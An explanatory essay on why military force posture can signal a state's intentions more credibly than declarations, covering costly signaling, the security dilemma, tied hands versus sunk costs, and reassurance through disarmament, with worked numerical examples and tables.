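# Why force posture can be a more credible signal of intent than declarations

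## What posture and declarations can tell a rival

Force posture means what forces a state has, where they are, how ready they are and what their equipment allows them to do. Declaratory policy means what the state says it will or will not do with those forces. Suppose a state keeps three armoured divisions, fuelled and with bridging equipment alongside, half a day's drive from its bank of a border river, while its foreign minister announces that it will never be the first to cross. The general staff on the far bank can observe both the posture and the declaration, and has to decide what the state is going to do.

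Scholars of international relations commonly argue that the staff should give more weight to where the divisions are than to what the minister says. According to the costly-signaling argument, a state that wants a rival to believe its aims must do something that a state with other aims would be unwilling to do. A state can make a promise whatever its aims, but moving its bridging equipment three hundred kilometres inland is a more serious loss if it plans to cross than if it does not. How far this holds for real governments, and for which acts, is much less settled than the argument suggests.

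### Why counting forces does not settle aims

If the staff ignored the minister and counted tanks, they would learn the neighbour's capabilities but not its intentions, which *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) treats as roughly the ways a state expects to act across a range of situations. The same three armoured divisions could belong to any of the three types of adversary described in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013). Expansionist states are determined to extend their power beyond their borders, opportunistic states would welcome a change in their favour but will not pursue it while the likely losses look high, and status quo states want only to keep their relative position. Opportunistic states are the hardest to identify, because they behave like status quo states as long as their rival is well defended.

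A build-up is not conclusive evidence of hostile intent either, because frightened states build up too. Measures one state takes for its defence can make another less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. The German scholar John Herz coined the phrase in 1950, and Jervis has traced the underlying idea back to Thucydides. In the standard modern account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have a measure as harmless as that. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, explained his country's position on naval disarmament to the Japanese between the world wars, he said that "Nobody wanted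 Japan to be insecure." He may well have meant it, but Japan was concerned about what the British ships could do.

Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on the railways that Britain and Russia might build near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author thought a British line would give Britain a defensive advantage and a Russian line would give Russia an offensive one. He favoured building and, as Jervis points out, never considered the case in which neither side built.

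Posture can still provide some evidence of intent. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile of the scholar, Snyder (2000) writes that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier or cheaper than attacking, and especially when observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state can then make itself safer without frightening its neighbours, and rivals can infer something about its intentions from the equipment it chooses. They would struggle to explain bridging equipment as river defence, or bunkers on the state's own bank as preparation for a crossing.

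How much evidence a state needs depends on how badly a mistake would hurt it. According to Jervis, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars was surrounded by sea and could wait for an aggressor to make its intentions clear before acting. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were plain, so it had to judge earlier and on less evidence.

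### Why a peaceful state and an aggressor make the same promise

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. The minister's announcement about the river fits this definition. If the country has no designs on the far bank, the announcement may spare it an arms race. If it plans to cross next spring, the announcement may be even more useful, because the neighboring country might delay its preparations. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) explains that a state whose goals conflict with its rival's has good reason to hide the conflict, because doing so avoids opposition now and may leave it better placed to exploit the rival later. The neighboring country knows this, so the announcement doesn't change its beliefs.

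Suppose, hypothetically, that the staff starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the neighbour plans to attack. Peaceful states and aggressors would all make the announcement, so hearing it leaves the chance at 30 per cent. But suppose 8 in 10 peaceful states would move their bridging equipment inland, and only 2 in 10 aggressors would. Out of 100 such neighbours, 56 of the 70 peaceful ones and 6 of the 30 aggressors would move it. If the staff sees the equipment move, it should therefore lower its estimate to 6 in 62, or about 10 per cent. If the equipment stays, the staff should raise its estimate to 24 in 38, or about 63 per cent. These results depend on the difference between 8 in 10 and 2 in 10, and in a real case the staff would have to estimate both figures.

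Signaling theorists call a state's hidden aims or resolve its type. Types pool when they act alike and so reveal nothing, as they do with the announcement, and separate when their different actions reveal which type each state is. In the example, moving the equipment only partly separates the types, which is probably the usual case.

Individuals face this difficulty as well as states. Quek writes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot credibly convey private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff. The best-known remedy is to incur a cost that a bluffer would be unlikely to accept. There are four kinds of such costs, which differ in when the state incurs them and whether it can recover any of the cost.

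Declarations and force posture differ only in degree as signals of intent. Some declarations are not cheap talk, because a leader who breaks a public pledge may later suffer for it at home or among allies. Even cheap talk may sometimes be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) argues that it can affect how a state perceives an adversary's intentions, in a setting where threatened states may arm or change alliances as well as fight or back down.

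Even a sincere promise may not last. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, since they may change their minds or lose power. Posture has some advantage here because forces take time to change. A state without bridging equipment cannot cross a river in force until it builds some, whoever is in power.

### Signals and indices

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, which Snyder summarises, Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state chooses to say or do to create an impression, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest state. An index is something observers take as evidence of how a state will behave because they believe it is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the state is.

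Snyder equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is close but imperfect, because a costly signal has features of both of Jervis's categories. A state chooses to send one, just as it chooses to issue a statement, but observers believe it for the same reason they would believe an index.

Posture can be either a signal or an index. A government that sends a warship past a disputed coast with journalists on board is sending a signal, because it wants its rival to see the ship and the rival knows this. The same navy's stock of shells, number of trained crews and tanker range follow from decisions the government probably made for its own purposes, so a foreign analyst who works them out will treat them as indices. One useful test is whether the state would have done the same thing if nobody were watching.

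Before the First World War, British ministers saw the German battle fleet as an index of German intent. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. On this reasoning, Germany did not need such a fleet to survive, so the fleet must have been meant for use against Britain. Jervis calls this view half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked what was obvious in Germany, that in any quarrel their own navy held German colonies and trade hostage.

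The case shows how much an index depends on the observer's theory. In another example, from Yarhi-Milo, some officials believe that governments in trouble at home start wars to distract their people. These officials treat unrest in a rival's cities as an index of aggressive plans, and one the rival is unlikely to stage. Officials who reject the theory infer nothing about foreign policy from the same unrest.

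An index can also be false. Once a state learns which facts its rival trusts, it has good reason to stage them. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology to conclude that the deceiver has a clear advantage in military deception. An observer who believes an index is hard to fake may be wrong. The staff on the riverbank therefore need to ask how much it would cost the neighbour to fake an empty bridging depot, and whether the equipment is in a shed two kilometres away.

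### Two messages that need different evidence

A state that moves its forces may be sending a resolve signal, meant to show that it will fight over something, or a reassurance signal, meant to show that it does not intend to attack. Yoder separates the two by whether a dishonest state would overstate or understate what it wants. In a dispute over an asset, a state gains by exaggerating how much it wants the asset, since the other side may then concede more. When the rival fears attack, a state gains by hiding how much it wants.

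The same military move can make a threat more credible and a reassurance less credible. Suppose two neighbours claim the same island in the river between them. If one moves a division up to the bank, the other may conclude that its neighbour will fight for the island, but also that it wants more than the island. Pulling the division back may ease the fear of wider aims but suggest that the neighbour won't fight. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on threats in the 1960s shaped the field, noted that a threat already contains a small reassurance, since "stop or I'll shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot either way. States in a crisis often need to convey a threat and a reassurance at once.

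Most of the evidence about costly signals concerns resolve. This may be partly because crises are easier to study than successful reassurance. A crisis has a date, participants and an outcome, so researchers can count who backed down. When reassurance works, the result is a war or an arms race that never happens. The people involved in a crisis also focus on resolve. Military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* say that President Kennedy's central question during the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, rather than whether there were nuclear-capable missiles on the island.

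Judging a rival's aims, however, depends on signals of reassurance. In Yoder's example, the United States and China know that they disagree over Taiwan, and each wants to judge how hard the other would fight. Washington is also unsure whether China will use its growing power to uphold or challenge the rules of the international economic order, and a display of firmness over Taiwan does little to resolve that uncertainty. Yoder's *How credible are China's foreign policy signals* describes optimists who credit China's cooperative signals and dismiss its uncooperative behaviour as unrepresentative, and pessimists who see the cooperation as misrepresentation and look to the assertive behaviour instead.

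Fairly few military acts might reassure a rival. Yoder lists cutting forces unilaterally, passing up easy opportunities to expand, entering arms control agreements, and doing without offensive weapons even where they would be the most efficient choice. Each involves giving something up, whereas many displays of resolve involve adding something. That is one reason to be cautious about applying findings on resolve to reassurance. Even if mobilising troops makes a threat more believable, sending them home may not make a promise more believable.

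### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models specify what each side knows and how much each type of government would give up by taking each action, then derive what a rational rival should believe. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and which assumption matters most, but not how often governments are in the situation it describes.

Experiments come closer to behaviour. Researchers give players, voters or officials the same scenario with one element changed, such as a troop movement in place of a speech, so that they can attribute any difference in responses to that change, but the stakes are small or imaginary. Statistical studies of crises and alliances examine real decisions on which lives depended. However, governments choose when to mobilise and may do so mainly where they expect it to work, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of mobilising.

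Archives hold the private judgements that researchers using other methods have to infer. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany, and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and during Reagan's second term. She did not judge whether the assessments were correct, because that would require knowing what German and Soviet leaders believed about their own intentions. Such research can establish what persuaded a government, but only in a handful of cases.

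Comparing pledges with deployments can show whether a state's forces matched its words. It can expose, for example, a government that promises never to use a weapon first while training its units to do so. Finding out whether a rival believed the promise also requires the rival's files, which are closed for AI programs. Outsiders can see some of what governments and companies build, buy or hold back, and can estimate what they spent or gave up, but there is little evidence yet of how rivals have interpreted those choices.

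## Models of threats: why paying a price makes a claim believable

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out the basic logic of costly signaling with a model of hiring. An employer cannot tell able applicants from the rest, and every applicant will claim to be able. Suppose able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the extra pay for graduates makes a degree worthwhile for able people but not for everyone else, only able people will get one, and the employer can safely pay graduates more. This works even if the degree teaches nothing useful. As Quek points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Spence assumed that education did not affect productivity, so the employer learns only from the applicant's willingness to bear the cost.

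Suppose two states claim a province, and one of them, the claimant, values it at either 10 or 3. The rival does not know which, but will give way if it is convinced that the value is 10. A threatening speech costs nothing, so either type of claimant will make one and the rival learns nothing from it. Mobilising troops costs 5. A claimant that values the province at 10 gains 5 if it mobilises and gets the province, while one that values it at 3 would lose 2. Only the first type will mobilise, so the rival can tell which type it faces by whether the claimant does.

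In Spence's model a degree costs some people more than others. Here both types pay the same 5, but they stand to gain different amounts. Either difference is enough to separate the types if the cost is neither too low nor too high. If mobilising cost 2, both types would do it, and if it cost 12, neither would. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, finds the same pattern in the cost of joining an institution. A low cost lets in states that would break the rules, a moderate one keeps them out, and a very high one also keeps out states that would obey the rules. To interpret a mobilisation, then, the rival needs a rough idea of what it cost and how much a bluffer would have been willing to pay.

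### Sunk costs and tied hands

Mobilisation in this example is a sunk cost, which the state pays at once and cannot recover whatever it does later. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared sunk costs with tied hands, where the state is penalised only if it later breaks its word. The usual example is a leader who publicly threatens war and would suffer at home for backing down, a penalty that scholars call an audience cost. Fearon modelled each kind of signal as a game. In both games leaders never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

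A few more numbers, in an illustration much simpler than Fearon's games, show how both results can arise. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the rival cares so much about the province that it will resist even a claimant it knows will fight. War gives the claimant an even chance of winning the province but reduces its payoff by 4. War is therefore worth 1 to a resolute claimant (half of 10, less 4) and minus 2.5 to an irresolute one, while giving up the province is worth 0.

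A resolute claimant that mobilises can expect to gain 3.2, net of the 5 it spends on mobilising. An irresolute one would expect to lose 2.6, so it does not mobilise. Now suppose the leader instead publicly pledges to fight, and would lose 10 in support if she broke the pledge. She loses nothing by pledging if the rival gives way, so a resolute claimant expects to gain 8.2. An irresolute claimant will also pledge, because it expects to gain 1.9. It gets the province four times in five and otherwise fights, since a war worth minus 2.5 is better than a penalty of 10.

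Both types do better with the pledge than with the troops. But if half of all claimants are resolute, mobilisation leads to war in 1 dispute in 10, and the pledge leads to war in 1 in 5. The extra wars involve claimants that did not value the province enough to fight for it before their leaders made the pledge. The rival learns nothing from the pledge about how much such a claimant wants the province, but it is right to expect a fight.

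Sunk costs prevent bluffing because they are too high for a claimant that would back down. It is harder to explain why leaders don't bluff with pledges. If breaking a pledge cost only 1, an irresolute leader could make it, hope the rival gave in, and retreat if the rival resisted. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that in Fearon's game a leader who values the stake highly can make backing down as costly as she likes, because she expects never to do it. In the example, once breaking the pledge costs more than 2.5, an irresolute leader who makes the same pledge will fight if the rival resists.

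But governments do bluff, and Fearon listed this among the puzzles his results created. In one of the best-known cases, Hitler sent troops in 1936 into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that was supposed to be demilitarised. France did not resist, because it thought resistance would probably mean war. According to Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, Hitler would not have fought. In 1939 Britain and France were willing to fight, but this did not prevent war. Slantchev therefore calls a threat credible if the state would carry it out, whether or not the opponent believes it.

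A more basic objection is that Fearon's result depends on an indivisible stake. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008) lets the two sides split the territory. Suppose a resolute claimant will go to war unless it gets at least half the province, an irresolute one will settle for 30 per cent, and the rival would rather fight than give up more than 60 per cent. If the resolute leader publicly commits herself to getting 55 per cent, an irresolute leader will do the same in the hope of a larger offer. To set herself apart, the resolute leader has to demand more than 60 per cent, and the rival then chooses war even though it now knows which type it faces. Tarar and Leventoğlu do find conditions in which public commitments make war less likely, but only because a moderate commitment, which both types make, forces the rival to improve its lowest offer. Since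 states can divide most territory, these results considerably weaken the case for public pledges as a source of information.

### Mobilising also improves the odds

The troops in the example were only an expense, but in a war they would also fight. Slantchev built a model in which mobilising both costs money and raises the chance of winning. He compares a leader's choice to a pair of scales, with the value of peace on one side and the value of war on the other. A public pledge takes weight off the peace side because it makes backing down hurt, while mobilising adds weight to the war side. If the scales tip, a state that would have backed down becomes willing to fight.

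The model has a defender, who holds a territory and decides how large a force to raise, and a challenger, who then decides whether to do the same. If the challenger mobilises, the defender can give way or resist, and if he resists, the challenger can attack or back down. In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender, and war costs the challenger almost nothing. Suppose both sides know that the challenger values the territory at 0.5. At the outset, the defender would rather hand it over than fight. But if he first spends about 0.37 on forces, surrendering would leave him with neither the territory nor the 0.37. He is now willing to fight, so the challenger gives up at once.

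The outcome is worse when the defender does not know how much the challenger values the territory, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The defender then raises a force of only 0.25. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.36 leave him alone, and those who value it at more than 0.55 raise a force of 0.50, which is large enough to make him give way. Challengers in between are willing to fight but not to raise a force that large, so they raise a smaller one and go to war. This happens in 19 per cent of all cases and in 30 per cent of those in which the challenger mobilises. By then the defender has understood and believed the signal, and he knows exactly what kind of challenger he faces. He still fights because the challenger's force is not large enough to make fighting worse for him than giving way.

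Bluffing is also possible. In another of Slantchev's examples, war is costly for the challenger, so the defender raises a force of only 0.07. Any challenger who values the territory at 0.33 or more then mobilises, and the defender gives way. About 13 per cent of these challengers are bluffing and would have backed down if he had resisted. He still gives way because the other 87 per cent would have fought, and their mobilisation has already worsened his chances in a war. Challengers who are willing to fight could set themselves apart from the bluffers by raising more troops, but unlike a pledge, extra troops cost money.

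The model also addresses doubts about whether mobilisation costs enough to be a credible signal. Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders in a crisis seldom worry much about the expense. Slantchev replies that this would matter only if mobilising did nothing but cost money. He argues that mobilising troops makes a threat credible largely because the troops would be useful in a war, and he concludes in *Military Threats* that gunboat diplomacy is unlikely to work without enough firepower to make a difference in a fight.

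### Base upkeep and bomb shelters

A state incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does next, while tied hands impose costs later, and only if the state breaks its word. Quek noticed that these two differences, in timing and in whether the cost depends on what the state does next, allow four combinations, of which scholars had named only two. He called the others installment costs and reducible costs.

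| | The state pays now | The state pays later |
|---|---|---|
| **Whatever it does next** | Sunk cost: building a base in an ally's country | Installment cost: running the base year after year |
| **Depending on what it does next** | Reducible cost: building civilian shelters, which save lives if war comes | Tied hands: a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |

An installment cost is one that a state must keep paying, whatever it does later. Quek's main example is the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. He cites 384 million dollars for building the special facilities inside existing airbases, and estimates that a single base costs about 260 million dollars a year to maintain. The estimate is rough because it divides the cost of the whole American arsenal evenly among its warheads, but it suggests that upkeep soon exceeds the cost of construction. Keeping the weapons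 there also carries risks that are hard to express in dollars, such as an accident or the loss of a weapon.

A rival learns something from upkeep only if it expects the upkeep to continue. Some future costs are unavoidable, for example when dismantling an installation would cost more than keeping it. Others depend on a parliament that may vote against the money next year, and Quek says that a state in this position may need to tie its hands as well. A promised base is weaker evidence than a finished one for the same reason.

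A reducible cost is one the state pays up front and partly recovers if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters do little to help an army win, but they make war less harmful to the country that has them. A state that would never fight gets nothing back for its money, so shelters are worth more to a state that means what it says. A state can also pay part of a war's cost in advance, for instance by buying weapons it would need for the war. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

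This may help explain why low-cost gestures sometimes work. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This report was one of three pieces of intelligence that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, shortly before he wrote his 26 October letter proposing a settlement. The others were a rise in the alert level of American forces and a journalist's leak that Washington was about to intervene in Cuba, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered. In Quek's experiments, however, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more believable even when they were low.

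### How far states really tie their hands

Fearon's second result implies that leaders should usually choose tied hands over sunk costs when they can. Slantchev doubted that audience costs could often be large enough to make a pledge binding, since breaking it would have to be worse for the leader than war. He thought it heroic to assume that damage to something as vague as national honour could outweigh the destruction of lives and property.

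Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that states avoid tying their hands. He examines five methods, most of them made famous by Schelling: creating a risk that a crisis will slide into war by accident, signing alliance treaties or making verbal commitments, stationing a few troops abroad whose deaths would force a response, appearing to be mad, and handing the decision to a machine. He finds that governments since 1945 have either not used these methods or used them in ways that left them free to stay out of a war. He writes that every alliance treaty signed in this period contains language that lets members decide for themselves whether to fight. He also argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to force their own hand.

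Reiter's explanation is that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, and the earlier example shows how strong that fear could be. If the damage to the claimant from war were 100 instead of 4, and the chance that the rival would resist stayed at 1 in 5, a pledge that bound the leader to fight would leave even the resolute claimant with an expected loss of 11. The extra risk of war that Fearon identified was tolerable when war did little damage, but between nuclear powers it outweighs almost anything a pledge could win.

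Reiter thinks leaders avoid some methods of tying their hands precisely because those methods would work, so he is not claiming that tied hands would fail to persuade. He says leaders do tie their hands, but only in narrow circumstances and as little as they can. He names President Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, as an exception. His evidence comes mainly from the Cold War, so it is a weaker guide to periods when losing a war did not mean national destruction.

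A rival should therefore check the exact terms of a pledge. Martin describes alliances and other institutions as weak commitments, which give states more to lose by breaking a promise but not enough to rule it out, and cites research finding that allies fail to honour their obligations in about a quarter of wartime cases. Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, partly because the treaties leave allies so much room to stay out of a conflict.

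He expects leaders to rely more on sunk costs, because these make a threat more credible while still letting them back down. If so, rivals will see deployments and spending more often than binding pledges. Slantchev's model suggests that backing down may be harder than leaders suppose, because forces that improve the odds of winning also make war more tempting. The two disagree partly because they have different deployments in mind. An armoured corps on the border changes the odds of winning, while a few hundred soldiers in an allied capital hardly do.

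### How words can inform without a price

Spence's employer needed the degree as evidence because every applicant would gain from the better job. In Trager's example, the better job is pilot and the other is flight steward, and the employer can simply ask applicants about their experience. An applicant who exaggerates his flying experience may end up at the controls, and he would suffer in a crash along with everyone else. He has good reason to tell the truth even though the lie itself carries no penalty.

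Trager argues that adversaries are sometimes in a similar position. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. It had not moved any troops or made a public pledge. Russia still expected Germany to support Austria from then on, and one Russian diplomat said the warning was why his government dropped the idea of war.

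The Russians had reason to believe the message because it was likely to damage Germany's relations with them. Russia might have responded by arming, finding other allies or striking first, and Germany would have had no reason to run these risks if it had not cared what happened to Austria. Trager distinguishes between paying 100 dollars to send a message and sending a free message that leads the listener to take 100 dollars from you. Game theorists call only the first a costly signal, but a bluffer has reason to avoid both.

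Refusing a compromise in private can also be informative. In 1859 Austria rejected a proposal combining disarmament with an Austrian withdrawal, and insisted on disarmament alone. The British ambassador, Lord Loftus, wrote that he had "not the smallest hope" of Austria agreeing to a compromise. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) argues that this refusal conveyed information about when Austria would go to war. A state willing to settle for less had a reason to accept, because holding out for more risked losing the settlement.

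The political scientist Anne Sartori offered another explanation, a state's reputation for honesty, in work published in 2002 and 2005. She argued that a state hesitates to bluff in private because, if the bluff fails, others will not believe it the next time, when it may be telling the truth. An irresolute claimant might be tempted to lie for a province worth 3, but not if it expects a later dispute over something worth 10. Trager thinks reputation matters in diplomacy but does not explain the case of 1876, when the Germans were worried about what would happen if Russia believed them.

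Reputation may deter states from bluffing with words more than from bluffing with troops. A state that makes a verbal threat and then does nothing is exposed as a bluffer. Slantchev points out that an opponent rarely tests a threat made with troops, because the troops would make a war go worse for it. A state that bluffs with troops therefore usually keeps both its reputation and the disputed province. In this one respect, a diplomatic note from a government with a good record could be harder to fake than a mobilisation.

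A state that receives no threat cannot conclude that the other side will not fight, though. A warning gives an opponent time to prepare, so a resolute state may say nothing and hope to catch its opponent off guard. Trager shows that war can break out for this reason even when the opponent would have given way if warned.

How much a declaration can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) draws on the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's finding that talk can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are more alike. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk conveys nothing. Most rivals' interests partly overlap. They disagree about a province, for example, but both would like to avoid an unnecessary war.

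A listener can therefore ask what reaction a liar would want. A bluffer has reason to fear the reaction to a threat, but an aggressor would welcome the reaction to a promise of peace, such as the minister's announcement about the river. A reputation for honesty makes the minister somewhat more believable, but an aggressor that expects to settle the matter with one successful crossing may not care whether anyone believes it afterwards.

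## Models of reassurance: giving up the means of attack

An aggressor would willingly make the minister's announcement about the river, so a peaceful state needs to do something an aggressor would not want to copy. The most direct way is to give up some of its means of attack, for example by melting down tanks or agreeing not to build long-range bombers. This would spoil an aggressor's plans, but it can also leave a peaceful state in danger if its rival is the aggressor. Models of reassurance address when a state can accept that risk and when taking it should change the rival's mind about the state's intentions.

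### Telling offensive forces from defensive ones

A rival can infer something from a state's lack of offensive weapons only if it can tell which weapons are offensive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis distinguished this question from whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. He argued that an advantage for defenders only makes the security dilemma milder, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces comes close to removing it.

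He expected that peaceful states could recognise one another and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need most. He also expected them to have some warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to build and deploy offensive weapons before it attacks, which takes time and is hard to hide.

The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons rests mainly on mobility. For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts, fixed guns and early-warning systems come close to this. Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbours' also came close, because it hampered any army that tried to cross the border by train, including Russia's own. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are close to purely offensive, since an attacker needs them to break through fortifications while a defender can usually manage with lighter guns.

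Diplomats between the world wars doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that some weapons clearly belonged to one type or the other, even if the line between them was blurred. Even a fort can help an aggressor. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany and would change their policies accordingly. Anti-aircraft missiles can hit only aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield.

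A peaceful state may also want offensive weapons. Jervis gives three reasons: pure defence may cost too much where attackers have a great advantage, the state may need to retake lost territory, or it may have promised to attack if its rival invades an ally. Keeping offensive weapons therefore does not show that a state is an aggressor.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual categories of offence and defence. When two states deter each other by threatening each other's cities, city defences become threatening, because a state that could shield its own cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis, writing in the 1970s, regarded missiles on submarines as defensive, because they were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against the other side's submarines. A state that wanted to show it had no plans to strike first could do without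 the forces that hunt missile submarines. But the United States also wanted such forces to protect its shipping in a long European war.

### Risks that only a peaceful state will take

The models reduce Yarhi-Milo's three types of adversary to two, which Glaser (2024) calls greedy and insecure states in *Fear Factor*. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but with an insecure one policymakers also have to consider the security dilemma. Glaser has long argued that military policy can reveal which type a state is. A greedy state that cuts its arms loses its chance to expand, while a state that seeks only security has more modest ambitions and so loses less from the same cut.

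Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, turned this into a theory of costly signals. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Willingness to take risks matters because a state that disarms can seldom be sure that its rival will not exploit the gesture.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to scrap its tanks, and being trusted afterwards is worth 5 to it whether it is peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful state would benefit from that trust by saving the cost of an arms race, and an aggressor by facing a rival that had lowered its guard. A peaceful state loses 2 by scrapping its tanks because it gives up some insurance, while an aggressor loses 8 because it gives up the means of taking what it wants. A peaceful state therefore gains 3 overall and scraps its tanks,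 but an aggressor would lose 3 and keeps them. The rival can safely trust any state that scraps its tanks.

This result depends on the losses from scrapping staying as they are. If the state could get its tanks back within a month, an aggressor that scrapped them would lose perhaps 1 from the short delay and gain 4 by imitating a peaceful state. Both types would therefore scrap, and the rival would learn nothing. A sensible rival would then stop trusting the state on this evidence, and neither type would have a reason to scrap.

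Now suppose instead that scrapping the tanks is permanent but exposes a peaceful state to attack, which raises its cost of scrapping from 2 to 6. Scrapping would then leave it with a net loss of 1, so it keeps its tanks, as does the aggressor. The rival therefore again learns nothing, and it should not treat the refusal to disarm as a sign of hostility.

The rival can still learn something if only some aggressors can imitate peaceful states. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the state is peaceful at 40 per cent, and believes that one aggressor in four would scrap its tanks because it could secretly replace them. Out of 100 states, 40 peaceful ones and 15 aggressors would scrap their tanks. If the rival sees the state scrap its tanks, it should raise its estimate to 40 in 55, or about 73 per cent.

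Whether 73 per cent is enough depends on what the rival has to decide. Suppose the two states are considering an arms treaty. A peaceful state gains 5 if both sides keep it, loses 5 if it keeps the treaty and the other side cheats, and gets nothing in any other case. It should therefore keep the treaty only if it thinks the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. It would cheat out of fear at 40 per cent but keep the treaty at 73 per cent, provided it also believed that the other side trusted it. Two peaceful states can fail to cooperate because one doubts the other, or because it thinks the other doubts it.

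Assuming that both types value trust equally may overstate how reliable the signal is. An aggressor that hopes to win by surprise might value a trusting rival at 10, and would then scrap its tanks even if it valued them at 8. The aggressor gains much less, and so has less reason to imitate a peaceful state, if the rival responds with trade or a new round of talks rather than by demobilising its army.

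### Five tests for a change in posture

An observer who wants to apply this reasoning to a real move can ask five questions about it.

**Differential cost** is how much more the move would cost a state that plans to attack than one that does not. In the example the difference is 6. The total cost is much less informative about intent. Equal costs could separate the types in the mobilisation example only because a resolute claimant valued the province more. They cannot do so in reassurance, because an aggressor values being trusted at least as much as a peaceful state does. A government could therefore burn a billion dollars in public without persuading anyone that it was peaceful.

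**Reversal time**, or how long the state would need to undo the move, matters relative to how long its rival needs to respond. A month is long if the rival can call up its reserves in a week, and short if the rival would have to restart its tank factories.

A move's credibility depends on whether the rival can see that it has happened and would see the state undoing it. If aggressors can cheat in secret, more of them will imitate peaceful states.

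The example treats the state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own decisions. In practice those losses may fall on an ally, a colony or an unpopular branch of the armed forces, and a leader who gives away somebody else's security has shown little about his own aims.

Armies retire old tanks whatever their governments intend, so a rival should not treat the scrapping of tanks as a sign of peaceful intent if an aggressor would have scrapped them too. A move that suits a peaceful government for its own reasons can still be informative if it would not have suited an aggressor.

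The table applies the tests to five common measures.

| Measure | Differential cost | Reversal time | Visibility | Who bears the cost | Would an aggressor do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing troops | High if an attack depends on surprise | Days or weeks, longer if barracks and depots close too | Good | Often an ally that loses protection | Perhaps, to save money or use the troops elsewhere |
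| Destroying weapons | High for modern weapons that an attack needs | Years if the factories have closed | Good if inspectors watch | The state and its army | Yes, if the weapons are obsolete |
| Limiting range | High if the likely target is far away, low if it is next door | Years for new weapons, less if the state can move old ones forward | Moderate, since tests reveal only part of what a weapon can do | The state, and distant allies it can no longer help | Yes, if it wants only nearby territory |
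| Leaving bases unfortified | High for a fleet that must fight far from home | Months or years of building | Good | The garrison and the local population | Perhaps, if it has already written the base off |
| Storing warheads apart from missiles | High for a surprise nuclear strike, low for an invasion with tanks | Hours or days | Poor, since the work happens inside depots | The state, which may lose warheads before it can use them | Perhaps, to prevent accidents or unauthorised launches |

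None of the measures does well on every test. Storing warheads separately, as China is usually said to do, is a real handicap to a state that plans to strike first, but a rival may find it hard to confirm and the state can undo it quickly. Destroying modern weapons under inspection does best, which may be part of the reason states seldom do it unilaterally. Withdrawals vary most in how well they do. An army that moves back 300 kilometres but leaves its fuel, ammunition and bridges in place avoids most of the work of returning.

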